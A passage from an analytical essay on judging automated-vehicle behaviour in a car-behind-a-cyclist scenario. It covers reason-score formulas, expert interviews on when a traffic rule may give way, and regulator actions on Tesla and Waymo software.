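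A real drive might not have lasted the full 35 seconds. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports expert interviews on the cyclist case, in which five of the specialists described the driver taking control and overtaking the cyclist.

### The trigger and the overtaking run

In the overtaking run, Suryana and colleagues add a supervising layer that compares each score $R_i$ with its threshold $\tau_i$ at every time step. It calls for a new path as soon as

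$$R_i < \tau_i \quad \text{for at least one stakeholder } i$$

The rule does not average the scores, so the policymaker's perfect score cannot make up for the driver's low one.

For the first 11 seconds the car follows the cyclist as before. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score drops below 0.7, and the planner generates a path that crosses into the left lane and returns. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dip during the pass. Once the car is back in its own lane and more than 12 m ahead, the scoring rules set all three scores to 1, so the final scores are no evidence that the cyclist was happy with the pass.

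The reported timing doesn't quite fit the published settings. Under those settings, the driver's score takes about 11.8 seconds of close following to fall to 0.7, and it would still be 0.74 at 11.5 seconds even if the car had been within 12 m the whole time. The difference is too small to affect the result, but one of the printed values is probably slightly off.

The trigger alone would not have got the car past the cyclist. The planner that Rahmani and colleagues describe excludes forbidden areas from its search, so it has no penalty to adjust. Suryana and colleagues' version has the traffic-rule weight instead. When the trigger fires, the planner can temporarily lower this weight so that the search considers paths through the opposite lane. They don't report how far they lowered the weight, and they treat the choice of replanning strategy as outside the study.

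The response is also the same whichever person's score triggers it. Lowering the penalty for entering the opposite lane makes sense when the driver has waited too long. But if the policymaker's score had fallen because the car was already on the wrong side of the road, the same response would lower the penalty for staying there.

### Why the tracking error stayed small

When the collision check in Rahmani and colleagues' design predicts a conflict, the software changes the reference trajectory. It cuts the path off where the car should stop and steadily reduces the reference speed to zero. The controller then follows this shortened path, so a car standing still behind a cyclist matches its reference trajectory exactly. In their tests, the car stayed within 0.2 m of its path even while braking for other vehicles.

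The controller's weights have a similar effect. Rahmani and colleagues weight the sideways error at 20, the lengthwise error at 1 and the speed error at 0, so being 10 cm off to one side adds 0.2 to the cost at each step, while driving 25 km/h below the reference speed adds nothing directly. Suryana and colleagues may have used other values, but their deviation plots also show distance from the path.

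Accurate tracking also makes the car less likely to replan. The planner computes a new path when the car strays too far from the old one or detects a new obstacle. Neither happens while the car stays on its path behind a cyclist it has already detected. Even a new search would not have produced a path in the opposite lane, because the fixed weights would have been the same.

Finally, the planner and controller don't record how long the car has been waiting. The controller looks only 1.3 seconds ahead, in 13 steps. After five seconds of waiting and after thirty, the car can be at the same distance from the cyclist and moving at the same speed, so the control problem is the same. The driver's and cyclist's scores still differ, because they include running totals of time.

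One pair of runs like this is enough to show that accurate tracking is no evidence of justified behaviour. This conclusion doesn't depend on the score formulas. The tracking error was tiny whether the car waited or overtook, so anyone who thinks it should have done one or the other must appeal to something else.

The controller and the planner are hard to separate in this design, because the collision check changes the controller's target and nothing triggers the planner while the car tracks its path well. This complicates the objection, which a control engineer could fairly make, that such failures are to be expected because the controller did its job and any fault lies with the planner.

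### Would a progress measure have been enough?

The waiting run would also have scored poorly on a simple measure of progress. At its average speed, the waiting car would have covered about half the distance by the time the overtaking car arrived.

There is good evidence that progress matters in simulated driving. Across the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared, NAVSIM's progress subscore was the best single predictor of the Bench2Drive driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, against 0.45 for the collision subscore. The collision subscores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays grow over a long route. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds might lower a car's progress subscore by 2%, but the same habit can make it miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually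 run out of time. They recommend that NAVSIM add a penalty for slow driving.

A benchmark that measures delay can still score the waiting car higher. nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded drives, is an example. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), a car fails nuPlan's minimum-progress check only if it covers less than 20% of the distance that the recorded driver covered. If that driver had overtaken like the car in the second simulation, the waiting car would cover about 50% and pass. But a car that drives more than 6 m in the oncoming lane gets a direction score of zero, and *Sequence of Expert* (2025) lists direction among the measures that multiply the total, so the overtaking car would probably score zero overall. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's creators, finds that the benchmark's measures reward conservative driving and calls for finer ones.

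Reason scores add information about who is affected. Suppose three cars follow the cyclist at a steady 5 km/h for 20 seconds, each at a different distance. They make identical progress and can have identical tracking errors. The published settings, with the distance formula as the companion study prints it, give these scores:

| Distance to the cyclist | Driver | Cyclist | Policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
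| 7 m | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10 m | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cyclist's column shows effects that a progress measure cannot detect. Progress is the same whether the car pressures the cyclist from 7 m away or leaves them undisturbed at 10 m. A pass that almost touched the cyclist's elbow would also get full marks for progress, but it would lower the cyclist's score.

The driver's column shows a weakness in the reason scores. At 13 m the driver's score is perfect, although this passenger will be exactly as late as the other two. The score is meant to represent efficient travel, but it measures time spent close behind a cyclist, so a car could follow at 13 m for an hour without setting off the trigger. The ordinary progress measure would do better here, and an evaluator would be wise to use both.

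### Getting past without reason scores

Unlike in the waiting run, the car in the overtaking run has reason scores, but it also has a new occasion to replan and temporary permission to use the opposite lane. The permission may account for most of the improvement.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, obtained a similar benefit without reason scores. They started from PDM-Closed, NAVSIM's reference planner. In its original closed-loop form, PDM-Closed fixes its possible paths at the start of a drive and cannot change lanes, so an obstacle can block it permanently. Their planner, RAD, looks for new paths at every time step and includes neighbouring lanes, even those for oncoming traffic. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving in the wrong direction or outside the normal driving area.

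On InterPlan, a set of simulated scenes with added obstacles and road users, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42. RAD has several other improvements, including a reward for getting closer to the destination, so the gain cannot be attributed to relaxing the rules alone. Still, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes that benchmarks label as hard mainly require the ability to change lanes.

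The trigger in Suryana and colleagues' overtaking run in effect worked as a timer, because the driver's score depends only on how long the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist. A simple rule allowing the car to use the opposite lane after the same amount of time would have produced the same drive. A third run with that rule would have been a useful comparison. Reason scores would be more useful in a scene where a timer would trigger at the wrong moment, for example if the cyclist became uncomfortable long before the driver became impatient.

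### What two runs leave open

The study has one road, one car and one cyclist. No participants sat in the car, rode the bicycle or judged the results, so the falling scores are predictions of how people would react. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, reprints the experiment with the same two runs.

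Suryana and colleagues warn that a threshold set too low would delay the response, while one set too high would make the car replan too often. For the driver's score, the threshold matters less than the formula's value for how long the driver will tolerate waiting. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would delay the trigger by only about 3 seconds, from about 10.5 to 13.5 seconds of close following. Raising the driver's tolerance from 10 seconds to 60 would delay it by 50 seconds.

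Oncoming traffic is the most serious omission. Suryana and colleagues note that their threshold does not capture how a human driver judges an oncoming car or a road with poor visibility. The design that Rahmani and colleagues describe would handle oncoming traffic badly, because its only response to a predicted collision is to stop on the path. If an oncoming vehicle appeared while the car was overtaking a cyclist, the car could stop in the opposite lane, directly in front of that vehicle. A human driver might instead brake and pull in behind the cyclist, or speed up and finish the pass.

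### When no path satisfies every threshold

Suryana and colleagues' formal statement of the driving problem is stricter than their trigger because it requires every stakeholder's score to stay at or above its threshold at every time step. On the road in the companion study, a car cannot pass the cyclist without violating that requirement.

The cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is closer than about 6.2 m. Even if the cyclist rides half a metre from the right-hand edge and a car 1.8 m wide passes with its wheels at the left-hand edge, their centres are only 5.6 m apart. This path also fails the policymaker's threshold, which the car breaks when its centre is about 1.8 m over the line. A car in the middle of the opposite lane is only 1.75 m over, so it could stay there for the whole drive without the policymaker's score setting off the trigger.

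If the car stays close behind the cyclist, it fails the driver's threshold after 11.8 seconds. Only dropping back more than 12 m satisfies all three thresholds indefinitely, and that does not help the passenger make their meeting.

Applied literally, the trigger would also fire again during the pass, when the car comes within 6.2 m of the cyclist, and call for a new path at a particularly bad time. Suryana and colleagues report only one new path and do not describe how the supervising layer should treat a low score that is likely to be brief. They state that the trigger "does not resolve value conflicts" and leave the choice among alternative paths to later work.

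One possible rule is to choose the path whose lowest score is highest. Overtaking through the middle of the opposite lane would leave 4 m between the centres of the car and the cyclist. The cyclist's score would then fall to about 0.45, assuming the car has not already spent more than 5 seconds within 8 m of the cyclist. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score is still above 0.7, so under this rule the car would keep waiting. It would overtake at about 14 seconds, when the driver's score also falls to 0.45.

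That rule treats a low score for the cyclist as no worse than an equally low score for the driver, and a few seconds of danger as comparable to a long delay. If a designer always put the cyclist's score first, the car would never overtake on this road.

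## Deciding whose reasons count, and when a traffic rule may give way

The researchers chose to evaluate the simulated car's behaviour against the reasons of a driver, a cyclist and a road policymaker, and gave each of them one reason. Another team might have added the driver stuck behind the car, or someone coming the other way. A reason left out has no effect on the scores, however carefully they are calculated.

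### Listing the people and their reasons

An evaluator can ask whom the manoeuvre or its alternative could hurt or delay, and who has authority over the road. When the automated vehicle is behind the cyclist, this gives at least five parties: the passenger, the cyclist, the drivers queueing behind, anyone approaching in the opposite lane, and the road authority. The company that wrote the software may be a sixth.

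The next step is to write down each party's reasons and the facts they depend on. "Waiting will make the passenger three minutes late for a meeting" is more useful than "The passenger wants to overtake", which only restates the manoeuvre in question. The first statement stops being true if the meeting is postponed, so an evaluator can later check whether the car's decision changes as well.

Researchers can draw up such a list themselves or ask people, as the interview study of 18 specialists did. Suryana's dissertation gives the fuller account of that study.

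### The interviews

The researchers began with people in their own professional networks, checked their publications, and asked early participants to suggest others. They contacted 35 people, and 18 agreed to take part. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, human factors, ethics and safety testing. The dissertation's participant list shows four countries, with seven people in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The dissertation also describes the participants as coming from seven countries, but that is the number of countries in which the researchers approached people.

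The interviews took place online. Interviewers first asked the experts what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The experts then watched the cyclist video and said what they thought everyone in it would do next, and why. Finally, they ranked three people's wishes by importance. The passenger wanted to pass the cyclist and reach the office on time, the cyclist wanted a safe distance from the car, and the road policymaker wanted the car and the cyclist to keep to their own lanes for everyone's safety.

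To analyse the opening answers, the researchers separated what the car should do, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for doing it, such as protecting people who are easily hurt. Where an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers inferred one from context. They grouped the reasons into thirteen categories and assigned these to the moral, strategic, tactical and operational levels. The last column below shows how many experts are cited for each category in the dissertation's summary table.

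| Category | Levels | Example of what the car should do | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction management | Moral, strategic, tactical | Predict what pedestrians will do and signal its own plans | 9 |
| Safety | All four | Leave extra room where the view is blocked | 8 |
| Rule compliance | Moral, tactical, operational | Obey signals as a "good driver" would | 6 |
| Fairness | Moral, strategic, tactical | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | 6 |
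| Social appropriateness | Moral, tactical | Drive courteously and without seeming to threaten anyone | 5 |
| Comfort | Strategic, tactical | Avoid harsh braking | 4 |
| Efficiency | Strategic, tactical | Avoid hesitation that disrupts traffic | 3 |
| Cultural adaptation | Moral, strategic, tactical | Follow local customs about who yields | 2 |
| Environmental impact | Moral, strategic | Drive smoothly to cut emissions | 1 |
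| Acceptance | Strategic, tactical | Drive in a way that passengers will accept over time | 1 |
| Continuous control | Operational | Keep monitoring the road, even on a routine drive | 1 |
| Control transition | Operational | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | Operational | Avoid relying on a driver to stay alert | 1 |

All thirteen categories had appeared by the fourteenth interview, which Suryana takes as a sign that the main themes had settled. But five of them came from only one expert each, so a different group might well have added others. Bicycle couriers and traffic police officers would be worth asking. The dissertation does not present the list as exhaustive.

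The assignment to levels is less secure. Before discussing their differences, the coders compared their independent judgements using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of statements on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa reached 0.77 for the moral level and 0.62 for the tactical level, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level.

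Some of the kappa values may be low because some labels were rarely used. If two coders each label five statements out of 100 as operational, and never the same ones, they still agree on 90% of the statements, but kappa is about −0.05. The researchers settled every disagreement by discussion, but a policy that ranks reasons by level, like the two-rule policy Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched, would still depend on classifications on which trained readers often disagreed.

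### How many experts wanted the car to overtake

The dissertation does not total the experts' recommendations. Its text names six experts who said the car should overtake and one who said it should stay behind. That expert, the only participant who specialised in law, argued that automated cars should continue to follow traffic rules. The dissertation reports no clear recommendation from the other eleven.

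The question asked experts to predict what the car would do, so six to one is not a vote on what it should do, although some experts volunteered that too. Several expected the car to wait because its makers had programmed it to obey the line, and five expected a human to take over. Only one, who had British law in mind, expected the car itself to overtake.

Three of the six supported overtaking because they thought a car following closely would make the cyclist uncomfortable or stressed. Others mentioned the disruption to traffic, the passenger's frustration, the driver's workload and higher emissions. The six supported overtaking only if it was safe, which included keeping enough distance from the cyclist. Experts who merely predicted an overtake added that the opposite lane had to be clear and that nobody should be at risk. Views were not always easy to classify. The dissertation counts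 one expert among the six but elsewhere describes the same person as an advocate of strict rule-following.

The ranking question produced firmer numbers, with seventeen of the eighteen experts answering it. The other refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should determine the car's behaviour and that weighing people's preferences was inappropriate. Twelve experts put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. Nobody put the passenger first or the cyclist last, which leaves only three possible orders, and the number of experts who chose each can be worked out from the published totals.

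| Order of importance | Experts | Manoeuvre if the order is applied strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 | Overtake in the opposite lane |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 | Wait at a safe distance |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 | Wait at a safe distance |

Suryana concludes that the safety of vulnerable people came first, the safety of the road system second and individual convenience last. Ten of the 17 ranked the policymaker above the passenger, but the most common single order put the passenger ahead of the policymaker.

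Read as a strict order, the experts' rankings favour waiting by ten to seven, whereas the recommendations they volunteered favour overtaking by six to one. Ranking the cyclist first doesn't determine whether the car should wait or overtake, because it can keep a safe distance either by hanging back or by passing wide, so the choice depends on who is ranked second. The experts probably didn't intend a strict order, and they were told that the cyclist wanted distance but not about the stress of having a car behind for several minutes.

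The questionnaire also contained a much more direct question, in which the experts had to rank three manoeuvres: staying behind, overtaking within the lane, and overtaking in the opposite lane. The 2025 preprint by Suryana and colleagues leaves the answers for later work, and the dissertation's chapter on the interviews stops at the previous question. These rankings would be better evidence of what the 18 experts wanted than anything in either text.

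### From the answers to principles

Suryana draws three principles from the interviews:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users takes priority over the interests of better-protected people, such as the car's passengers.
2. The car obeys the law by default. It may depart from a rule, within careful limits, when obeying would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for instance by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks to others. Safety must be "fully maintained".
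3. Any departure must serve the public good and not only the convenience of the people in the car.

In the more permissive preprint, Suryana and colleagues wrote that a car should favour "pragmatic actions" when strict compliance interfered with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as the car stayed safe. Getting the passenger to the meeting on time could therefore justify crossing the line, whereas the later version allowed this only if the cyclist or other road users also benefited.

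Both versions draw on the same interviews. The dissertation adds the ranking answers, in which nobody put the passenger first, and this may explain the stricter wording. But the change also means that the principles depend a good deal on the researchers' interpretation, so an evaluator who cites "the experts' view" should specify the version.

Neither version gives a way to tell whether safety has been fully maintained. Overtaking, like all driving, always carries some risk, and one of the experts noted in the opening questions that a car allowed no risk might never move. A workable principle would have to compare the risk of passing with the risk of continuing to follow. It would also have to set a limit on how much extra risk is acceptable and for whom, which the interviews do not provide.

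### Who was missing from the interviews

Specialists in automated driving judged how much the wishes of cyclists, passengers and road authorities should matter, because no one took part in any of those roles. These specialists may know little about what it is like to cycle in front of a car every day. The dissertation limits its findings to the views of Western experts.

This is a modest weakness when drawing up a list of reasons. A good reason is still good if only one specialist thought of it, and specialists are well placed to notice reasons that depend on how the technology works, such as a driver's declining attention. The weakness matters more when ranking reasons, because the result could change depending on who takes part. A survey of the public would be more representative, but a majority can also be wrong about what justifies a manoeuvre. Surveys and interviews can both reveal reasons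 that the designers overlooked and show which priorities are in dispute.

### Whether impatience should count

A passenger's impatience does not itself justify crossing the line, but it can affect safety, so an evaluator has reason to consider it as well as the lost time. The interviewees who expected the driver to take over thought delay or discomfort would prompt it, and another expert wanted the car to keep its occupants comfortable for this reason. If a frustrated driver is likely to take over and pass badly, a careful pass by the software might be safer for the cyclist. The reason for overtaking is then the cyclist's safety, and the driver's impatience is evidence about what will happen next.

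This argument holds only if the passenger can take over. In a driverless taxi, the passenger's impatience poses no such danger, although their discomfort may still deserve a little weight. An evaluator should therefore record lost time, discomfort and the chance of a takeover separately. The study's coding guide makes these harder to tell apart by defining strategic, tactical and operational reasons as "motivations or intentions".

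### Whether the road authority only wants cars to keep in lane

Road authorities paint a double line usually to prevent head-on collisions where drivers cannot see far enough ahead. Treating their reason as "keep in lane" leaves out that purpose. In the simulation, the policymaker's score falls by the same amount whether the opposite lane is empty or a lorry is approaching, and the lorry driver has no score.

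Suppose the car pulls out 12 m behind the cyclist and returns 12 m ahead, gaining 24 m. At twice the cyclist's speed, as in the interview scenario, it travels 48 m in that time. An oncoming vehicle at the same speed as the car covers another 48 m. The purpose therefore requires the car to see at least 96 m of empty road before it starts, whatever its speed, and more if it has already slowed down and must accelerate. The experts read that the opposite lane was "currently empty", but not how far anyone could see.

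One good reply in defence of the simpler measure is that lane-keeping has a value of its own. Drivers approaching a bend rely on others to stay on their side, and they can do so only if others don't make private exceptions. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's rule replaces some of the reasons behind it, so people who accept the authority do not weigh those reasons again each time. The expert who refused to rank the three people seems to have held a similar view. If this view is right, the policymaker's reason should not be weighed against the passenger's.

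The second reply is that software repeats its decision in every car that runs it, while a driver who crosses the line decides only for one car. If 3,000 cars each crossed a double line once a day, and misjudged the road ahead once in 10,000 attempts, there would be about 110 misjudgements a year. An authority might reasonably accept occasional exceptions by human drivers and still refuse to have one built into a fleet.

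An evaluator can respond by attributing two reasons to the authority: preventing head-on collisions, which depends on how far the car can see, and keeping traffic predictable, which doesn't. A car that crossed the line with 300 m of clear road would then do well on preventing collisions and badly on predictability.

### Where the law already makes an exception

Some conflicts between a rule and a reason disappear when the evaluator checks the rule's wording. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code forbids crossing double white lines, the equivalent of double yellow lines in the United States, when the nearer line is solid. But it allows a driver to cross them to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less if it is safe and the road is clear. The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h, so the overtake that lost the car points for breaking the rule would have been lawful on a British road.

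One of the British experts had this exception in mind. In the interview scenario, where the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, it would apply only if the car was doing 20 mph or less. In Ohio, a driver may instead cross the line to pass a vehicle moving at less than half the speed limit, if the driver can see far enough ahead and can pass without speeding.

Both exceptions resemble the experts' conditions, but a legislature wrote them down and everyone on the road can know about them. They also give a designer definite rules to program. If a policymaker's reason score penalised every crossing equally, a car would lose points for doing what the authority allows.

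### What American regulators have done

Tesla once made its own exception to the rule that drivers must stop at stop signs. An option in Full Self-Driving Beta let the car roll at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through a junction with stop signs on every approach, but only if the car had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall the 53,822 cars with the software and disable the feature through an update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

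The rolling stop matched the permissive version of the experts' principles fairly closely, because the car broke the rule only under conditions meant to keep people safe, and doing so saved time. It failed the stricter version because the benefit went almost entirely to the occupants. On this point, the regulator acted more in line with the dissertation than with the preprint.

NHTSA's later investigation of Full Self-Driving concerns conduct that nobody defends as a deliberate exception to a traffic rule. The agency opened it in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars, and was examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crash reports, a car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which does not by itself establish a defect but can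 lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk.

In the newest Tesla case, NHTSA has yet to decide whether to grant a petition to investigate claims that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It began considering the petition on 9 October 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. One of the 18 experts had suggested that matching the speed of surrounding traffic can be safer than keeping strictly to the limit. That argument may hold on a fast road, but it is weak beside a school, where the low limit protects children who may step out unexpectedly.

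Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had a longer dispute over school buses. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall over a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for such a bus and then drive past it. The company said it had finished the repair on 17 November.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according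 to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. The company says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that the total number of incidents is hidden and that the query is not a finding. A lack of citations is weaker evidence that the repair worked than a lack of violations would be, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees it and acts on it.

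The rule against passing a stopped school bus protects a child whom the car may be unable to see, so an apparently clear road is little evidence that passing is safe. The wait is usually short and does the child no harm. By contrast, the wait behind the slow cyclist can last for many minutes and may be unpleasant for the cyclist, whom the car is trying to protect. The case for an exception is strongest where the car can check that the danger behind the rule is absent, and where obeying the rule places a real burden on someone other than the passenger. Crossing a double line might meet both conditions on a long straight road, but not before a bend, where the car can't see whether the road ahead is clear.

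NHTSA acted on the rolling-stop and school-bus cases without waiting for a collision, so it is risky for a company to rely on the argument that a violation was harmless. But these cases don't amount to a federal ban on every justified exception. NHTSA's recall powers concern safety defects, states write most traffic rules, and none of the cases involved a car that crossed a line to give a cyclist more room.

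### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats safety and legality as separate requirements. To be authorised as self-driving, a car must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An infraction is roughly something that would be an offence if a human driver did it.

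The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for the roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The first aim is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also applies to more situations than the driver models in UN Regulation 157, which cover braking in a few motorway conflicts.

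It is less clear how the Act would treat deliberate rule-breaking. "Acceptably low risk" suits a car that occasionally misreads a sign, but it is an awkward description of a car designed to cross a solid line whenever the road looks clear, because that car is practically certain to break the rule in those situations. A manufacturer could argue that such situations are rare, so the risk over a whole year's driving is still low, or that a careful and competent driver would sometimes do the same. It would need such an argument if the car crossed the line to pass a cyclist riding at 12 mph, but not at 8 mph, where the Highway Code already permits it.

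The safety principles could settle this by stating whether a planned infraction is ever acceptable and, if so, on what evidence. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the full system in operation in the second half of 2027. Until then, the Act provides a promising standard, but there are no past decisions to show how officials would judge the car behind the cyclist.

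### What the public wants

There is little direct evidence on whether people want automated cars to bend traffic rules. In a 2018 consultation, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through a crowd of pedestrians. The answers were divided. The people and organisations who responded had chosen to take part, so their answers cannot be taken to represent the public.

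The larger studies that Suryana cites cover a different question. The Moral Machine project collected judgements about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and found marked differences between cultures. Some of its scenarios included people crossing illegally, but in those the pedestrian was breaking the rule, not the car. Judgements about whom to spare are of little help in deciding whether a car may cross an empty lane.

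In another study of crash dilemmas, published in 2016, participants generally approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save a larger number of people, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. A better survey could easily find a similar split over overtaking a cyclist. The same person might want their own car to overtake when they were late, but object when someone else's car overtook them on a bicycle.

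Complaints to regulators are one-sided in a different way. People may well report a robotaxi they see passing a school bus, but they have no reason to write to NHTSA when they are glad their own car bent a rule. One of the 18 experts thought people are more likely to trust a car that behaves like a human driver, as long as it stays safe. A fair test would ask the same people to judge the overtake as the passenger, the cyclist and an oncoming driver, and tell them how much of the road ahead the car could see.

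## Turning a reason into a number

Once an evaluator has decided whose reasons count, each reason needs a formula that converts measurements from the drive, such as distances and times, into a reason score. In the formulas that Suryana and colleagues wrote for the cyclist case, the score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, then decays exponentially as the car goes further beyond it. How well such a score matches what a cyclist or passenger would think depends on where the limits lie and how fast the score falls, and there is little evidence for those numbers.

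### The formulas

The policymaker's score depends only on the car's position across the road:

$$R_{\text{policymaker}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ e^{kx} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the car's sideways distance from the centre line in metres, positive on its own side of the road and negative on the wrong side.

The driver's score depends on time spent close behind the cyclist:

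$$R_{\text{driver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{12} < 10 \text{ or } d > 12 \\ e^{-k(t_{12}-10)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The distance between the car and the cyclist is $d$ metres, and $t_{12}$ is the total number of seconds the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist.

The cyclist's score is the product of a safety part and a comfort part, $R_{\text{cyclist}} = R_{\text{safety}} \times R_{\text{comfort}}$, where

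$$R_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > 8 \\ e^{-k(8-d)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{comfort}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{8} < 5 \text{ or } d > 8 \\ e^{-k(t_{8}-5)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and $t_8$ is the total number of seconds within 8 m.

The decay constant $k$ is 0.2 throughout. Each score therefore reaches the acceptance threshold of 0.7 when the car is past the limit by

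$$\frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{0.2} = \frac{0.357}{0.2} \approx 1.8$$

in whatever unit the formula uses. That is why the three scores reach 0.7 after 11.8 seconds of close following, at 6.2 m from the cyclist and at 1.8 m over the line.

Because $k$ has the same value for metres and seconds, one metre further over the line, one metre closer to the cyclist and one more second of waiting each reduce the relevant score by 18%. Suryana and colleagues give no argument for treating these as equivalent, although they note that designers can adjust the constants.

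The source cited for the exponential shape is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 work on decisions under risk, which found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. That work was about gambles, so it can't show whether a cyclist's comfort falls exponentially, linearly or in steps as a car gets closer.

### A reversed sign

The supervision paper prints the cyclist's safety formula with the subtraction reversed, as $1/e^{k(d-8)}$. Within 8 m the exponent is negative, so the formula would reward the car for getting closer to the cyclist, with the score rising above 1 and reaching 4.1 at 1 m.

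Suryana and colleagues print the formula correctly in the companion paper. Suryana's dissertation has the reversed sign in the chapter on supervision and the correct one in the chapter on comparing trajectories. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the supervision paper describes the scores dipping while the car passes the cyclist, and the reversed formula would have made the cyclist's safety score rise.

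An evaluator can easily catch mistakes like this before using a score function by entering a few extreme values, such as 0 m, 8 m and 100 m, and checking that the scores stay between 0 and 1 and rise or fall as intended.

### Scoring legality

A car in the middle of the oncoming lane scores $e^{-0.2 \times 1.75} = 0.705$, just above the policymaker's threshold. If the lanes were 10 cm wider, it would score 0.698 and be flagged.

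The formula also penalises small crossings little, if at all. If $x$ refers to the middle of the car, a car 1.8 m wide can have 0.9 m of its body over a double line and keep a perfect score. A car with its wheels at the far edge of the 7 m road still scores 0.59. The policymaker's score therefore stays well above zero unless the car leaves the road, whereas the driver's and cyclist's scores can fall almost to zero.

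The companion paper defines the distance slightly differently, as measured from "the lane centerline". If that means the middle of the car's own lane, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 3.5 m away and scores 0.50, well below the threshold. The supervision paper's definition is more explicit and probably the intended one, but anyone repeating the calculation would need to know which distance the software used.

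Suryana and colleagues chose a sliding scale because the experts they interviewed wanted the car to overtake gently and return promptly, which suggests that a smaller violation is better than a larger one. The scale is a sensible way to compare two illegal passes, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a pass was legal. The companion paper acknowledges that police officers, for example, may see compliance as yes or no.

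An evaluator can use a yes-or-no entry to record whether any part of the car illegally crossed a line, allowing for exceptions such as the British one for passing slow cyclists. A car that broke the law only moderately could then no longer pass on legality. A separate measure of how far and for how long the car was over the line would help to compare the paths that break the rule.

### The driver's patience

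According to the supervision paper, the distance and time limits come from two studies, a field test with cyclists and a German survey of drivers. In the survey, *Reported pushy driving against cyclists in Germany* (2024), Hagemeister and Bertram showed 695 drivers a sketch of a cyclist ahead whom they could not easily overtake. They asked how often the drivers did various things to make the cyclist give way, how legitimate these were and how well they worked.

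The three sets of answers were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.80). Drivers who wanted the cyclist out of the way reported more pushy driving, and those who aimed to be safe and friendly reported less. The survey is good evidence that some drivers put pressure on cyclists, but an evaluator can't derive a waiting time of 10 seconds or a distance of 12 m from answers about habits and attitudes.

The survey also suggests caution about basing the limit on drivers' feelings. The drivers who push most tend to think pushing is legitimate, so a limit based on their patience would favour the behaviour that the cyclist's score is meant to protect people from.

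The companion paper cites research linking waiting time and time pressure to impatience. This supports a score that falls as the wait gets longer, but it doesn't establish where the fall should begin. Ten seconds seems short. A car following at 5 km/h on a road where it could do 30 km/h loses 50 seconds every minute, so after 11.8 seconds it is only about 10 seconds late, which is often less than the delay at a red light.

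The 12 m limit causes a different problem. The parameter table describes it as the distance at which the driver feels "too close", which has more to do with comfort or safety than with efficiency. If the reason is efficiency, an evaluator can calculate the delay directly:

$$\text{delay} = t - \frac{s}{v}$$

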